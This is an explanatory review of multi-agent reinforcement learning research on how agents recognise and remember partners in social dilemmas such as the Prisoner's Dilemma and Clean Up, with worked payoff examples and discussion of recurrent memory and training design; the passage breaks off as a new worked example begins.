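# Partner identification and recurrent memory in multi-agent reinforcement learning experiments on cooperation

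## What does it take to cooperate with one partner and not with another?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers use it to study how cooperation arises by putting agents in a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate, and observing what they learn to do. An agent that cooperated with everyone would be easy to exploit, and one that cooperated with no one would miss most of the available reward. Conditional cooperation is a middle course, in which an agent cooperates more with co-players that have cooperated than with those that have not. A co-player, or partner, is any other agent in the game, whether it is still learning or follows a fixed rule. To cooperate conditionally, an agent must treat one partner differently from another, which it can do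 only if something in its input, memory and training makes the difference between partners matter.

### Learning from reward

At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as a small picture of its surroundings or a list of recent moves, and takes an action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on observations. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward, a number the environment gives after each step. An episode is one run of the game from start to end.

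An agent maximises its return, which *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) defines in the usual way as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is at most 1. The choice of γ matters a good deal for cooperation, which tends to reduce an agent's reward now and increase it later. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sets γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37 per cent of its weight, compared with less than 0.01 per cent if γ were 0.9.

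The agents in that work learn independently. Each has its own network, with no shared weights, and its own stream of experience. An agent that learns this way using only the reward the game gives it is a selfish learner. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) describes such an agent as treating the other player as just another part of the environment. But the other player is also learning, so its behaviour changes, and the theoretical guarantee that an agent's performance will improve assumes an environment whose behaviour stays the same.

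A plain network computes its action from the current observation alone. A recurrent network, commonly a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, also carries an internal state from step to step, so earlier events can affect what the agent does now. This recurrent memory is separate from the network's weights, which change only through training.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and reciprocity

The simplest social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, used payoffs that are easy to work with. The agent's own payoff is:

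| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | −2 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, the agent gets 2 more by defecting. Greed favors defecting against a cooperator (4 rather than 2), and fear favors defecting against a defector (0 rather than −2). Yet two defectors get 0 each, while two cooperators get 2 each. These payoffs fit the donation game, which *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* describes. In that game, a cooperator gives up c to give its partner a larger benefit b. Here c is 2 and b is 4.

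If the players meet only once, both should defect. Repetition changes this, but only if nobody knows which round will be the last. In a game of ten rounds, neither player has anything to lose by defecting in the tenth. Since both will defect in the tenth round whatever happens earlier, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every round back to the first. Baker therefore had each training episode stop after any step with probability 0.1, which gives ten rounds on average and no final round to plan for. A continuation probability of 0.9 has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9.

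In such an open-ended game, a player can make its cooperation depend on what the other has done. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that it does well with cooperators, that a steady defector can exploit it only briefly, and that it can return to cooperation after an accidental defection. It also encourages the partner to cooperate, because cooperation is the best reply to a player committed to tit-for-tat if the partner values future rewards enough.

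Tit-for-tat is a form of direct reciprocity, in which an agent decides how to treat a partner based on how that partner treated it, whereas in indirect reciprocity the decision depends on how the partner treated others. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, direct reciprocity relies on individual memories of a given group member and indirect reciprocity on a group's collective memory. This collective memory takes the form of a reputation, which is others' summary assessment of an agent's past conduct. To use reputations, a group needs a norm with two parts, which *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* calls an assessment rule (how an action changes the actor's reputation) and an action rule (how to treat someone with a given reputation).

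Direct reciprocity is simpler than reputation when there are only two players, but it scales badly because an agent must accurately remember its last dealings with each partner. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* points out that this becomes a problem in a well-connected population of even moderate size. An agent in a group of five has four records to keep, while one in the population of 32 that Son and colleagues studied may have 31. With reputation, an agent doesn't need to have met every partner, but it has to rely on other agents' assessments.

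### Clean Up

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player chooses between two moves labelled "cooperate" and "defect". In a sequential social dilemma, cooperating or defecting takes a long series of moves in a simulated world, and no single move is cooperative in itself. Much of the research on partner identity uses one such game, Clean Up, which *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) described for groups of five.

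The players move about a two-dimensional grid that contains an orchard and a river. A player earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Pollution builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples. In the version that Hughes, Zhu and colleagues used to train their artificial agents, the chance of regrowth falls linearly as pollution spreads, and reaches zero once pollution covers 32 per cent of the river. A player can remove pollution with a cleaning tool that works only at close range, so it has to leave the orchard, walk to the river and aim. Cleaning earns no reward and takes time that the player could have spent picking apples, and any player can collect the apples that grow as a result. Training episodes begin with the river so polluted that no apples grow, so nobody can earn anything until someone cleans.

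Players can also fine one another. A fine reduces the reward of the player that imposes it by 1, the value of one apple, and the reward of the player that receives it by 50. When people played the game in 2025, the amounts were 4 and 40. In the seven-player version in *Melting Pot 2.0 (2022)*, a suite of games for testing how agents fare among unfamiliar co-players, a hit from the beam removes the target from the game for 50 steps instead of imposing a fine.

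A player that cleans also eats some of the resulting apples, so the rules alone don't establish that this is a social dilemma. Hughes and colleagues tested this in 2018 by removing the cleaning ability from some agents, so they could only free-ride, and giving the rest a small group reward to encourage them to clean. They then compared what the two types earned for each mix of players. Free riders earned more than cleaners as long as enough others cleaned, but a group of only free riders earned nothing.

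A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can withhold cooperation from a defector, but a player in Clean Up who stops cleaning the river to punish a free rider also punishes everyone who did their share. The player can still fine an individual. Conditional cooperation in Clean Up therefore has to mean something looser, such as cleaning more when playing with others who clean, or fining those who do not.

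### Recognition, memory and a reason

An agent that cooperates conditionally must tell its partners apart, remember what each of them did, and have a reason to act on what it remembers.

An agent with only one partner doesn't need to tell partners apart. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) restricts its method to two-player games partly because any defection must then come from the one other player, who can be punished directly. With a third player, or with partners that change from round to round, an agent needs an identity signal, which is anything in its input that distinguishes one co-player from another, such as a colour, a number or a fixed input slot.

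An agent can respond to a partner's record without knowing whose it is, provided the record is shown with the partner. In some of Son and colleagues' experiments, agents choosing a partner saw each candidate's recent moves but nothing that identified the candidate; in others they also saw an index number. An agent without the number can still avoid a defector based on the moves it sees, even though it could not later pick out the same defector from among other agents. Conditional cooperation therefore strictly requires only that the agent can connect its current partner with the right history, and recognising the individual is the most general way to do so.

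Memory can likewise sit inside the agent, in a recurrent state, or outside it, in a summary that the designer adds to the observation. An agent needs memory of some kind to reward a partner's past cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich observe that in their two test games, an agent that sees only the current screen cannot sustain cooperation, because the screen doesn't show how the partner behaved earlier.

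The agent's reason to treat partners differently is easier to overlook, because people usually already have one, while an agent starts without any. An identity signal is extra numbers in the agent's input, and training makes the policy depend on them only if doing so raises the agent's reward. The partner's behavior may provide the reason. Baker notes that a learner trained half the time against tit-for-tat and half against constant defection will follow its opponent's lead, cooperating with the first and defecting against the second. The reason may also come from an intrinsic reward, a term the designer adds to the agent's reward to encourage certain behavior. Without either, an agent can identify every partner and remember every interaction perfectly and still treat them all alike.

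### How much recognition is enough?

An invented example shows how an agent's reason to cooperate can depend on being recognised. Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma above with a partner that recognises it with probability q in each round. The partner plays tit-for-tat when it recognises the agent and otherwise cooperates, as it would with a stranger. After each round, the game continues with probability d. Should the agent cooperate?

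If the agent always cooperates, its partner does too, and the agent earns 2 in every round. Its expected total is 2 + 2d + 2d² + ..., which equals 2/(1 − d).

An agent that always defects earns 4 in the first round, since tit-for-tat opens with cooperation. In each later round it earns 0 if the partner recognises it and 4 otherwise, an average of 4(1 − q). Its expected total is 4 + 4d(1 − q)/(1 − d).

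Steady cooperation does at least as well when 2/(1 − d) is at least 4 + 4d(1 − q)/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 2 ≥ 4 − 4dq, or dq ≥ 1/2. The chance of a next round, multiplied by the chance that the partner then recognizes the agent, must be at least 1/2.

With d = 0.9, as in Baker's games, steady cooperation earns 20. Steady defection earns 40 if the partner never recognises the agent, 22 if it does so half the time, and 4 if it always does. Cooperation therefore earns more than defection only when q, the probability that the partner recognises the agent, is above 5/9 (about 0.56).

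The condition is so simple because the payoffs can be read as gifts. By cooperating, the agent gives up 2 now. In return it gets the partner's cooperation in the next round, worth 4, but only if there is a next round and the partner connects the agent with what it did. In general, dq must be at least c/b, the ratio of cost to benefit. Son and colleagues used a benefit five times the cost, and with that ratio the same partner would need to satisfy only dq ≥ 0.2.

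The threshold stays the same if the partner defects, rather than cooperates, whenever it fails to recognise the agent after the first round. A defector no longer gains from going unrecognised, but a cooperator now loses from it, and the two changes cancel exactly. However generous the partner is on average, the agent has a reason to cooperate only to the extent that the partner's behaviour depends on the agent's own record.

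Forgetting the agent's last move has the same effect as failing to recognise the agent. If the partner recognises the agent eight times in ten, and on those occasions recalls its last move seven times in ten, the effective q is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and cooperation is only just worthwhile. If the future is too short, with d below 1/2, the condition fails even at q = 1. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world (2026)*, a mathematical analysis of learning dynamics, similarly found that reinforcement learning can lead self-interested individuals to cooperate when they value the future over short-term temptation.

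The example assumes a partner that already reciprocates, but when both players are learning from scratch, neither starts with such a partner. Baker's selfish learners faced these payoffs with d = 0.9. Each saw both players' last moves and had only one opponent, so it could not confuse that opponent with anyone else. This puts dq at about 0.9, far above the threshold, yet they still ended up defecting against each other. Memory makes cooperative equilibria possible, but as Lerer and Peysakhovich stress, it does not remove the equilibrium in which both players always defect. Against a partner that always defects, cooperation earns −2 a round and defection earns 0, so a selfish learner has no reason to start cooperating.

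The evidence so far suggests that recognition and memory are not enough, but Morozov and Feigel (2026) make a serious case that they can be. In *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma*, they modelled evolving populations and obtained high levels of cooperation without kinship, spatial structure or explicit reciprocity. Players only had to recognise opponents consistently over repeated encounters and vary their willingness to cooperate with the opponent. Morozov says in Neuroscience News' *Cooperation Emerges Naturally Through Recognition* that, in many scenarios, cooperation arises by itself once players remember past opponents and respond to each of them consistently. But selection on a population is a different process from an individual agent learning from reward, so the result may not carry over to individual learners.

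An identity signal can even reduce cooperation among learning agents. When Son and colleagues let agents choose partners and showed them only the opponent's last move, adding the opponent's identity pushed the rate of mutual cooperation below 0.3, significantly lower than without it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that learned to cooperate when they had to infer their opponent's type from play, but fell into mutual defection when they were told the type at the start. These results raise the question of whether identity and memory are enough for agents to learn to cooperate with one partner and not with another, or whether experimenters must also give them a reason to use that information by changing the reward, the training partners or the agent's design.

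## What can agents in these experiments see of each other, and how long do they remember it?

Some identity signals pick out an individual player, while others show only a player's type or recent behavior.

### Identity signals

Colour is the most familiar signal. In the Clean Up experiment that Hughes and colleagues published in 2025, human players in the identifiable condition saw each member of their group in a different colour. In the anonymous condition, they saw their own avatar in blue and all the others in lavender. A unique colour identifies a player but doesn't show what that player has done. Participants had to watch for that, and on 94.3 per cent of steps part of the map was outside a participant's view.

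Colour can also show behaviour instead of identity. In Allelopathic Harvest, a *Melting Pot 2.0* game in which sixteen players plant and eat berries, an avatar takes the colour of the berry its player last planted, and may turn white when the player eats. A red avatar therefore shows that its player recently planted red, but its colour doesn't distinguish that player from others who did the same.

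Numbering the agents is a more direct way to identify them. Son and colleagues gave each of their 32 agents an index and showed it to opponents as five binary digits, so agent 13 appeared as 01101. Each agent kept its index throughout the experiment, so the index identified it at every meeting, however far apart the meetings were.

Weis and colleagues normally gave their agents no identifier, but for one comparison they gave them a list of ten numbers at the start of each game. If the opponent followed a fixed rule, the numbers encoded its complete strategy by giving its probability of cooperating and of defecting in each of the five situations it could face. If the opponent was another learning agent, every number was zero, so a learner could tell that it faced another learner, but not which one.

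An agent can also identify a partner by where the partner's record appears in the input. If a network that chooses partners receives all the candidates' records in one list, in a fixed order, the thirteenth entry always describes agent 13 and needs no label. According to Son and colleagues, an earlier partner-selection design by Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi gave its selection network information about identity implicitly. Son and colleagues instead applied one small network to each candidate's record separately, so that they could choose whether to include the index.

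A fixed slot identifies an individual agent only if the same agent always fills it. In the baseline training for *Melting Pot 2.0*, an agent's player number varied between episodes, but its role, which determines what a player can observe and do, stayed the same. Bach or Stravinsky, a two-player game in the suite, rewards players for coordinating, but each player prefers a different outcome. The experimenters trained two "Bach fans" and two "Stravinsky fans" for it. A partner's role alone would not show a Bach fan which of the two Stravinsky fans it had met.

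Another approach is to give agents a precomputed record of their partners' behavior. Hughes and colleagues gave their artificial Clean Up players five numbers, one for each member of the group, measuring how much that player had cleaned recently. At every step, each number shrinks to 0.97 times its previous value, then rises by 1 if the player cleaned. The number for a player that cleaned continuously would approach 33, and if the player then stopped, it would halve in about 23 steps. An agent with a co-player in view can therefore tell how much that player has been cleaning without having watched it clean. The experimenters made the artificial agents anonymous by adding heavy noise to these numbers.

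The human players saw a similar record, shown as coloured bars, but only in the identifiable condition. That condition therefore changed both whether people could tell each other apart and whether they could see what each of them had contributed.

The most elaborate signal is a separate history for each partner, which both identifies the partner and records its past behavior. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents store both players' moves from their last two meetings with each co-player, along with an assessment of that co-player between −1 and 1.

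### Where the memory sits

The Clean Up agents and the *Melting Pot 2.0* baselines store what they remember of a partner in the recurrent state of an LSTM with 128 units. The same units must also hold everything else an agent needs to track, such as where it last saw apples, and none are reserved for information about partners.

Weis and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit, a sequence model related to the LSTM. It compresses the history of the game into 128 numbers as it plays, without looking back at a transcript. It has much less to compress than a Clean Up agent, because each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has only four possible outcomes and a game lasts 100 rounds.

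The table that Song and colleagues gave their agents has a separate entry for each partner, so information about one cannot overwrite information about another. However, the designer has to decide what to keep. Each entry has room for two meetings, so a betrayal three meetings ago is recorded only through its effect on the assessment. Two meetings is still a fair share of an agent's meetings with one partner in an episode. If all ten agents pair off at random at each of the 50 steps, any two of them meet between five and six times on average.

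Finally, memory can be held in the network's weights. The agents that Son and colleagues trained have no recurrent state and see only an opponent's last one, five or ten moves, sometimes with the opponent's index. An agent that sees one move and no index has two possible inputs, and so four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the opponent's last move, or do the opposite. Adding the index raises the number of possible inputs to 62, two for each of 31 opponents, so the agent can learn a different response to each opponent.

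A lasting grudge against agent 13 would then have to be stored in the weights. It would form slowly, because one bad encounter changes the agent's behaviour only as much as the next training update changes its estimate of the value of cooperating with agent 13. It could not form after training stopped. Hughes and colleagues froze the weights before testing their Clean Up agents, so during the test the agents could learn about one another only through their recurrent state.

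### Learning to remember

A network with a memory still has to learn what to store in it. Recurrent networks usually learn by backpropagation through time. The training procedure works backwards from a result and calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered the recurrent state at each earlier step, and through it the result. The cost of this grows with the length of the sequence, so researchers commonly truncate it. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which credits the technique to Williams and Peng (1990), gives the truncated calculation as a sum over the last T steps:

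J_t = Σ (C_t · C_{t−1} · … · C_{k+1}) · B_k, for k from t − T to t

J_t is the total effect of the weights on the recurrent state at step t. B_k is their direct effect at step k, and the C terms carry that effect forward from each step to the next. The sum omits anything the network did more than T steps earlier.

The Clean Up agents were trained on sequences of 100 steps (T = 100), though an episode lasted 1,000. *Melting Pot 2.0* also cut its episodes into sequences of 100 steps, though an episode of Allelopathic Harvest lasts 2,000. Suppose one agent free-rides at step 50, and remembering this would help another agent at step 400. The second agent's recurrent state may still hold some trace of the free-riding. But the network cannot learn to store that trace directly from the reward at step 400, because the two steps belong to different training sequences.

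Hughes and colleagues based their set-up on *IMPALA* (2018), a training method whose code DeepMind published as *scalable agent*. In this code, the recurrent state passes from the end of one 100-step sequence to the start of the next, but the training signal does not pass back across that boundary. The sequences do not overlap, so two events 60 steps apart fall within the same sequence only about 40 per cent of the time.

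Truncation makes long memories harder to learn, but not impossible. A network that learns to retain information for 80 steps may also retain it for 300. Training can also encourage longer memory indirectly, because at the end of each sequence it uses the network's own estimate of future reward in place of the rewards still to come. If keeping a partner's record makes that estimate more accurate, training reinforces keeping it, and over many updates this effect can extend back from one sequence to the one before.

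The network's state at the start of each training sequence also matters. *Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019), summarising work by Kapturowski and colleagues, reports that starting every sequence from a blank state prevents a network from learning long-term dependencies in tasks that rely heavily on memory. One remedy is to save the state the agent had at that point, as *scalable agent* does. Another is a burn-in, in which the network runs through the first few steps to let its state settle, then trains on the rest. *Tuning the burn-in phase in training recurrent neural networks improves their performance* (2026) found that adjusting the length of this phase can significantly improve results, although its experiments covered forecasting and modelling physical systems, not games.

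This makes negative results harder to interpret. If a recurrent agent doesn't respond to what a partner did several hundred steps earlier, remembering it may not have increased the agent's reward, or the training may have been poorly suited to teaching the agent to remember.

### How far ahead the reward reaches

Remembering a partner helps an agent only if the resulting reward still has enough weight to matter after discounting. The table shows how quickly the Clean Up agents' discount factor of 0.99 reduces the weight of future rewards, and how quickly past contributions lose their effect on the agents' scores.

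| Distance in steps | Weight of a reward that far ahead | Share of a past contribution still in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% |
| 500 | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | practically 0 |

An agent that gave up one apple now for the sake of its reputation would need to gain about 150 extra apples 500 steps later to make up for the loss. The discount factor, the contribution score and the truncated training all imply a similar horizon of roughly 100 steps. A Clean Up agent can therefore learn fairly easily to respond to who has been cleaning over the previous 100 or so steps, a tenth of an episode, but it has little incentive to build a reputation that will benefit it in the second half of the episode.

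Weis and colleagues' games fit this horizon much better. Some of their agents had the same discount factor of 0.99, but a game lasted 100 rounds, so at the start a reward in the final round counted for 37 per cent of its full value. The training loss also covered the entire game. Their agents could use the early rounds to work out what an opponent was like and still have most of the reward ahead of them.

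### From one episode to the next

A human player can resent in a second game what someone did in the first. Whether an artificial agent can respond to another agent's behavior in an earlier episode depends first on whether its recurrent state is kept between episodes.

Hughes and colleagues do not say whether they cleared the agents' recurrent memory. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) first reported the experiment, with the same set-up. In *scalable agent*, the LSTM's state resets to zero whenever an episode ends. This is common practice, and RLlib, a widely used training library, does the same by default, according to a reply to LukasNothhelfer in *How to reset rnn states at episode end in a torch model?*

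The Clean Up training procedure also suggests that the recurrent state was cleared between episodes. Training ran 2,000 copies of the game in parallel, and each copy began a new episode by drawing five agents at random from a population of 120 and loading their current weights. Any recurrent state left over in a copy would usually have passed to a different agent. The contribution scores certainly restarted from zero in every episode.

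Even if the state did survive, an agent would seldom have the chance to retaliate against a particular co-player. Each agent had four co-players out of a possible 119, so any particular one was present in 4/119 of the episodes it played, or about one in 30. If a whole episode counts as one round, and an agent cares about the next episode but nothing after it, the chance of a rematch limits dq to 0.034 even with perfect recognition. Under the condition from the previous section, dq ≥ c/b, cooperation would then have to bring a benefit about 30 times its cost.

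The agents probably had no incentive to consider the next episode. *scalable agent* sets the discount factor to zero at the end of an episode, so rewards from later episodes add nothing to the return the agent learns to maximise. An agent trained this way gains nothing by leaving a good impression in the closing steps.

Only the weights carry over between episodes during training. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, or 100,000 episodes, and so shared more than 3,000 episodes with each of the 119 other members of the population. That is plenty of experience for learning how to treat an individual. But a contribution score measures how much a player has cleaned and doesn't identify the player, so the agent would need some other mark, constant across episodes, to connect that experience with the right partner.

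Each group of five human participants stayed together for seven episodes in each condition and could remember the earlier ones. The artificial agents also played seven test episodes in fixed groups, but with frozen weights and, most likely, a blank recurrent state at the start of each. So only the humans could have built reputations over the whole session. This may not have mattered much, since Hughes and colleagues found no significant change in the human groups' returns between the first and last episodes of either condition.

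Some experimenters have built agents whose memory spans several episodes. But where the state resets, the indefinite future that reciprocity depends on has to fit inside a single episode. Song and colleagues' agents start each episode with every assessment at zero, so their reputations too have 50 steps in which to form and bring any benefit.

### When the partner is a copy

Recognising a partner is of little use if training has made all the partners nearly the same agent.

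With parameter sharing, which *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces back to Tan (1993), a single network controls every agent. In the typical arrangement described by *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agents also pool their experience, and each update uses random samples from that pool. Suppose agent A cooperates with agent B and loses out, and training then makes the network more likely to defect. Every other agent, including B, also becomes more likely to defect, because they all use that network. A therefore cannot learn how to respond to B without changing B's policy too. The same paper includes a variant that divides the agents into ten groups with one network each, so the population has ten distinct policies however many agents it contains.

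Agents that share a network can still act differently if their inputs or recurrent states differ. Designers often encourage this by adding an identifier to each agent's observation, which *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) recommends as a way to give agents some independence. The identifier is the agent's own, so the network can behave one way as agent 3 and another way as agent 7, but agent 3 still needs some other input to know that it is facing agent 7.

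Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, raises the same difficulty. The copies cooperate or defect for the same reasons as the agent, so the population may never contain both reliable cooperators and habitual defectors, and without that mixture agents have little reason to learn to tell partners apart. When a copy does defect, its recent experience explains the defection better than any lasting trait does.

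The Clean Up agents avoided this problem in training, since all 120 had their own weights. The baselines in *Melting Pot 2.0* avoided it in training but not in testing. Most games had exactly as many agents in training as players, and no agent filled more than one place in an episode. The seven *Melting Pot* agents trained for Clean Up therefore met in every episode and had ample opportunity to adapt to one another's habits, whereas those of Hughes and colleagues met a given partner in one episode out of 30.

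At test time, however, the experimenters filled each available place by drawing from the trained agents with replacement, so one agent could appear several times in the same game. If five of the seven places in a Clean Up test went to trained agents, there would be an 85 per cent chance of at least one duplicate. Duplicates have the same weights and differ only in what has happened to them since the episode began. An agent that had learned in training to trust one companion and avoid another could therefore play alongside two copies of either one, or alongside a copy of itself.

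## Do agents that seek only their own reward make use of who their partner is?

Selfish learners use their memory of a partner when that partner follows a fixed reciprocating strategy. When they train against one another, they mostly end up defecting regardless of who the partner is or what it has done. Sandholm and Crites (1996) found both results in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

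### Tit-for-tat as a partner, and another learner

Barto (1996), who led the project, described the experiments in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks*. The agents used Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the return from each move in each situation and increasingly chooses the move with the higher estimate. Each agent received 0.3 when both cooperated and 0.1 when both defected, while a lone defector received 0.5 and its partner nothing. Each pair played 300,000 consecutive rounds, and the experimenters judged them on the last 100. Some agents stored their estimates in a lookup table with an entry for each combination of recent moves. Others used a recurrent network, which could in principle retain information from any earlier round.

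Both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat. The experimenters also varied the discount factor for an agent with a lookup table. With these payoffs, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate if the discount factor is above 2/3, to alternate between defecting and cooperating if it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to always defect if it is below 1/4. The agent found the best reply in all 100 games at each of 19 settings.

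Two learners did much worse when paired with each other. Although a discount factor of 0.95 gave future rewards substantial weight, Barto reports that "clear cooperation seldom emerged". Pairs with lookup tables cooperated most, but some settled into a repeating pattern in which both agents cooperated in one round and only one cooperated in the next. Cooperation was significantly lower if either agent had a recurrent network. Among agents with lookup tables, the one with the longer memory did slightly better than its partner, but pairs cooperated most when both remembered just one move.

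The recurrent agents may not have had enough practice, so their results don't show that memory hurts cooperation. Under the standard schedule, agents stopped trying random moves after about 6,200 rounds, but recurrent agents needed tens of thousands of rounds to learn to cooperate even with tit-for-tat. Barto suggests that they needed a longer period of exploration. The comparison between partners is more informative. The same kinds of agent used their memory well against tit-for-tat but failed to cooperate with each other. They could therefore learn from a partner's moves, but they lacked a partner that rewarded cooperation.

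### The selfish baselines of 2017

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used deep reinforcement learning to train pairs of selfish agents in two simulated games. In Gathering, the players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a player from the game for a while. This gives the shooter no direct reward, but leaves it alone with the apples. Agents learned to fire more often when apples grew back slowly and when a removed player stayed away longer. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture gives more reward if both are close by. The wolves learned to hunt together more often when this bonus was larger.

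These agents had small networks with no recurrent memory, and each saw its opponent in red. They could react to where the other player was but not to how it had behaved earlier in the episode. They did react to position when doing so increased their reward. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where hitting a rival requires aiming, and less inclined to hunt alone in Wolfpack, where a joint capture requires coordination.

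More patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, defected more in both games, although patience is usually supposed to help cooperation. It helps only if the partner will later respond in kind, which a partner without memory cannot do. Leibo and colleagues explain that in Gathering, the benefit of removing a rival comes only after a delay, so a patient agent values it more.

Lerer and Peysakhovich used Coins, a game in which two players move around a small board collecting coins of two colours. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2. In 100 training runs, selfish agents learned to pick up coins of both colours. Two of them playing together averaged 2 points each per game, compared with 68 for agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

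*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that a single bit of memory can be enough to sustain cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the agents in Coins had no memory and saw only the current board. Like the agents in Gathering, they could not have reciprocated even if doing so had increased their reward. The two baselines therefore can't show that selfish agents ignore what they remember.

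Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiment with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a better test because the agents saw both players' last moves. The experimenters made conditions favourable to cooperation by starting each game as if both players had just cooperated and continuing it with probability 0.95 after each round. The agents could have learned tit-for-tat, but they learned to cooperate reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better move in a single round, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma.

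As with Sandholm and Crites's agents, changing the partner changed the result. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish agent in Coins against a fixed "teacher" that kept a running total of what its partner had gained by departing from cooperative play. When the total became too large, the teacher stopped cooperating for long enough to make the partner lose more than it had gained. Against this teacher the selfish agent learned to cooperate, whereas against an unconditional cooperator it learned to take everything. The payoffs explain why:

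| Partner in Coins | Points for cooperating | Points for taking every coin |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 68 | 109 |
| The reciprocating teacher | 65 | 32 |

The learner probably had no memory of its own, but it didn't need one, because the teacher kept the record.

Selfish agents still fare badly on newer software. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, built fast versions of nine gridworld dilemmas, mostly derived from Melting Pot, and trained agents either on their own rewards or on a reward common to the whole group. Four of their games show the size of the gap:

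| Game | Average return, own reward | Average return, common reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 164 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 505 |

In Commons Harvest, apples stop growing back if players pick a patch bare. In Gift Refinement, a token triples when one player gives it to another. Two players who exchanged gifts would both gain, so it would help to remember who gives back, yet selfish agents earned only about a fifth as much as agents with a common reward. The main results came from agents that shared one network, but Guo and colleagues found that separate networks learned in essentially the same way. The published settings for Clean Up list no recurrent network, so this replication probably also involved agents without memory.

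A selfish agent may also gain little by going first in Clean Up. In this version, apples grow only if at least three of the seven players clean the river, so an agent that starts cleaning while everybody else free-rides gets no apples.

### Why a partner's identity and record go unused

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets −2. At the start of training, a network chooses its moves more or less at random, and its choices hardly depend on what happened before. An agent's partner is also untrained, so it will behave much the same in the next round whether the agent cooperates or defects in this one. Defecting therefore earns the agent 2 more than cooperating in this round and doesn't reduce its later rewards, so training makes defection more likely.

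An identity signal doesn't change this. Suppose that, early in training, agent 3 happens to cooperate 70 per cent of the time and agent 7 only 30 per cent. An agent that can tell them apart can predict that it will earn more with agent 3. But it earns exactly 2 more by defecting than by cooperating with either of them, so knowing which one it faces doesn't help it choose a move. Training changes an agent's policy according to how much better one move is than another, and since that difference is the same for every partner, the agent has no incentive to base its moves on the identity signal.

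The same goes for memory. An agent may remember that its partner cooperated in each of the last five rounds, but if the partner would have cooperated whatever the agent did, the best reply is still to defect. As all the agents learn to defect, their behaviour also becomes more alike, and soon there are no differences between partners left to predict.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give the exact condition for escaping this. They define a player's degree of reciprocity as its probability of cooperating after the other player has cooperated, minus its probability of cooperating after the other has defected. This is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player that always cooperates or always defects, since neither responds to its partner.

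Suppose the partner's degree of reciprocity is r, and the agent cooperates in one more round out of every ten. The partner will then cooperate in r more rounds out of ten. Each extra act of cooperation reduces the agent's reward by c and adds r times the benefit b, so it raises the agent's total reward only if r exceeds c/b, which is 1/2 with these payoffs. The worked example on recognition gave the same threshold for dq, but here the players do not discount the future.

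The threshold makes reciprocity hard to learn gradually. Against a partner whose degree of reciprocity is 0.3, defecting still earns more reward than cooperating, so a selfish learner will treat that partner much like one that doesn't respond to its actions. Two untrained networks start with degrees of reciprocity near 0. Neither gains from cooperating until the other is more than halfway to tit-for-tat, but moving toward tit-for-tat brings no gain unless the other cooperates in return.

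### What memory and a label would be worth

An invented example shows how much the other partners matter. An agent plays ten rounds of the same Prisoner's Dilemma with each partner it meets. Half of the partners play tit-for-tat and half always defect. Baker describes this mixture, but the numbers are added here.

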